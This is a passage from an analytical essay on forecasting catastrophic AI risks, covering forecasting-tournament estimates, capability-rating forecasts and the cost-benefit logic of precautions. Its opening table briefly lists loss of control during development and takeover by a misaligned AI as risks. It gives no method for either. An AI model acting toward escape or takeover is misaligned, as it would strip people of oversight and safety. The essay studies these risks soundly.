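Researchers usually classify AI risks by cause. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one scheme that separates malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures and rogue AI, and another that separates misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. To apply the automation record, it is more useful to ask who has to be using AI before the harm can happen:

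| Risk | Who has to use AI | Protection from slow deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Mass job losses | Employers across the economy | Strong |
| Accidents in infrastructure and transport | Operators of the systems concerned | Moderate, since one large power grid could be enough |
| Mass surveillance and repression | One government | Weak once that government has adopted it |
| Military accidents | A few armed forces | Weak |
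| Biological attack | A small group | Weak for information, though the physical steps remain |
| Cyberattack | A small group | Very weak, and slow adoption by defenders makes it worse |
| Loss of control during development | The developer | None |
| Takeover by a misaligned AI | Disputed | Strong if AI needs many organisations to give it power, weak if one developer is enough |

Where each risk sits in the table is a judgment, and some could move. An AI race, for example, could push companies and governments to deploy faster in several rows. Still, discounting a forecast because robotaxis arrived later than predicted is reasonable for the first row but has almost no justification for cyberattacks or accidents during development.

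### Extinction estimates and forecasting records

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared experts with superforecasters because, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains, the two groups have different claims to knowledge about the future. They disagreed widely about AI. These are the median estimates, where a catastrophe means that more than 10% of people die within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left:

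| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | About 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | About 6 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | About 8 |

The groups were furthest apart, in relative terms, on the earliest date, so part of their disagreement seems to be about timing.

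Superforecasters also gave lower probabilities than experts to the AI advances that soon happened. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between people's accuracy on the 38 questions with known outcomes and their views about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The experts' better forecasts of these advances therefore don't show that they are right about extinction.

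This result is less decisive than it sounds. Only four of the outcomes concerned AI capability, so most of the accuracy score reflects questions about other subjects. The most and least accurate groups were also only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which suggests that participants differed too little in skill for a correlation to show up. And a specific mistake can matter even if overall accuracy doesn't. Someone who thought extinction unlikely because they expected slow AI progress now has a reason to raise their estimate, regardless of how accurate they were on other subjects, such as hydrogen prices.

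Waiting until 2100 won't show which forecast was better either. If humanity survives, the forecaster who said 0.38% will have given that outcome a probability of 99.62%, and the one who said 3% will have given it 97%. Survival would therefore favour the first forecaster by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03. If humanity doesn't survive, no one will be left to compare the forecasts. Testing them means looking at earlier events that would have to come first, such as AI reaching a dangerous capability.

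### Forecasts of dangerous capabilities

The AI Digest survey asked about such events. OpenAI rates its models' dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise during 2025:

| Risk area | Change in rating | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Happened |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Happened |
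| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Happened |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The average Brier score for the three that happened is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% to everything. If the three were unrelated, forecasts of 60%, 65% and 30% would imply only a 12% chance that all of them would happen. This is mild evidence that the respondents expected dangerous capabilities too late, even though three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

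Respondents were furthest off on the third area. Epoch AI reports that many doubted a model could come up with truly novel threats, and they seem to have been right. But OpenAI would also raise the rating if a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and respondents didn't expect that. Epoch AI notes that a 2025 biosecurity study found a similar error among superforecasters and biology experts. AI had already reached a capability that most of the experts in that study expected only after 2030.

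So the dates forecasters predicted for dangerous capabilities, like those for benchmarks, have more often been too late than too early. None of this shows that they underestimated harm. OpenAI's ratings are the company's own judgments about what its models could help someone do, and it might raise a rating out of caution. A higher rating also doesn't mean that anyone has carried out an attack.

### A major AI-caused harm by 2050

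The expert panel has since estimated the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the medians as 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. In 2022 superforecasters were much less worried than experts, but the questions then were about far larger disasters, so the reversal doesn't show that superforecasters have changed their minds.

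This forecast will be much easier to check. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, had a 50% chance of coming by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a one in three chance by 2035 and one in six by 2031. One event, or none, will still be weak evidence about calibration, but far more informative than survival to 2100.

The panellists most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Slow deployment is a good reason to expect infrastructure errors later, because somebody has to put AI in charge of the infrastructure first, but it is a poor reason to expect the same delay in cyberattacks. Past automation hype therefore justifies discounting only part of the 62%, and readers can't tell how large that part is without knowing how the panellists divided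 the probability between causes.

Panellists also estimated the risk separately for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is still a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, again defined as the deaths of more than 10% of people, at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one that large occurred.

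These figures show how an error in forecasting capability affects a forecast of risk. For simplicity, suppose slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 20% chance should put the risk at 3.6% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%). If new results raise that chance to 50%, the risk estimate rises to 6%. In this example, correcting a large underestimate of progress raises the risk estimate by about two-thirds. The estimate also depends on the 2% and 10% figures, which nobody has been able to test.

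### When the same precaution suits both forecasters

Deciding what to do about a risk is different from estimating it. A precaution can be the right choice even if the danger usually doesn't occur, as in the road-salting experiment. Two people who disagree about a probability can still choose the same precaution.

Suppose a certain AI accident would do $100 billion of damage. One forecaster gives it a 5% chance of happening in the next ten years, and the other gives it 1%. They agree that a monitoring system would halve the probability. For the first forecaster the system prevents an expected loss of $2.5 billion (0.05 × 0.5 × $100 billion), and for the second $0.5 billion. Whether it is worth buying depends on the price:

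| Cost of the system | Expected net gain at 5% | Expected net gain at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| $1 billion | $1.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| $3 billion | −$0.5 billion | −$2.5 billion |

If the system costs $0.2 billion, both should buy it despite their disagreement, because both put the probability above 0.4%, the point at which the system pays for itself. At $1 billion that point rises to 2%, which lies between their estimates. The fivefold disagreement then determines whether to buy, so better forecasts would be worth paying for. At $3 billion neither should buy it, because the break-even probability is higher than both estimates.

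A discount for past hype may not change the decision either. If the second forecaster halved the 1% to 0.5% because past automation arrived later than predicted, the system would still prevent an expected loss of $0.25 billion, more than the $0.2 billion it costs.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules, but Narayanan and Kapoor see neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model for AI risk. Estimates vary by orders of magnitude, and nobody can be sure whether a given policy would lower the risk or raise it. This is a strong objection to treating 5% as a measurement, but a weaker one to the break-even question, which requires knowing only whether the probability is above or below 0.4%. Estimates that ranged from 0.01% to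 5% would still leave that question unanswered.

The calculation also stops being useful for extinction if someone counts the loss as infinite. Any precaution that reduces the risk at all then seems worth any price, so the calculation gives no basis for choosing between a cheap measure and a ruinously expensive one.

Their alternative is to begin with measures that would help whichever view of AI is right, such as early-warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. *Radical Optionality* makes a similar recommendation, but assumes a real possibility that AI will bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years. It argues that governments should build the capacity to deal with such a change now, because nobody knows what the AI will be able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a change of that size to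 take decades, but they could support much of the same spending.

### The cost of false alarms

A worthwhile precaution will usually look like a waste afterwards. Suppose there were 100 unrelated threats like the one above, each with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and each with a $0.2 billion system that halves that chance. The systems would cost $20 billion in total and prevent an expected $50 billion of damage. But about 99 of the 100 threats would have caused no damage even without the systems, and critics could list them as false alarms, just as people list failed predictions about robots.

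A precaution does more harm when it restricts what people may do. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how the US government once limited exports of encryption software, proposed that it should always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Had the restrictions lasted, they might have prevented some crimes but also kept a large part of the digital economy from developing. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example to argue against restricting AI, but they admit that other restrictions were more workable. Because enriched uranium is hard to get, controls on nuclear weapons have been at least partly enforceable, though very expensive.

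A restriction can also create risks of its own. Suppose the $0.2 billion measure limits access to advanced AI, leaving hospitals without the best defensive tools and raising the chance of a separate $20 billion loss by three percentage points. That adds $0.6 billion to the measure's expected cost, for a total of $0.8 billion. Both forecasters expected a net gain before this risk was included. The one who says 5% still expects a net gain of $1.7 billion, but the one who says 1% now expects a net loss of $0.3 billion, so they disagree about whether to adopt the measure.

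Governments already face such choices. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The expert panel's median forecast is a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. If the danger turns out to be small, people who lost access will have lost it needlessly, including security staff who would have used the models for defence.

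False alarms can also somewhat reduce trust in forecasters. This risk is greatest when the same people make several kinds of prediction at once. For example, someone might warn that AI will eliminate half of all office jobs by 2030 and will also make cyberattacks much easier. The first prediction is likely to be wrong, and listeners may then dismiss the second, even though it never depended on the first.
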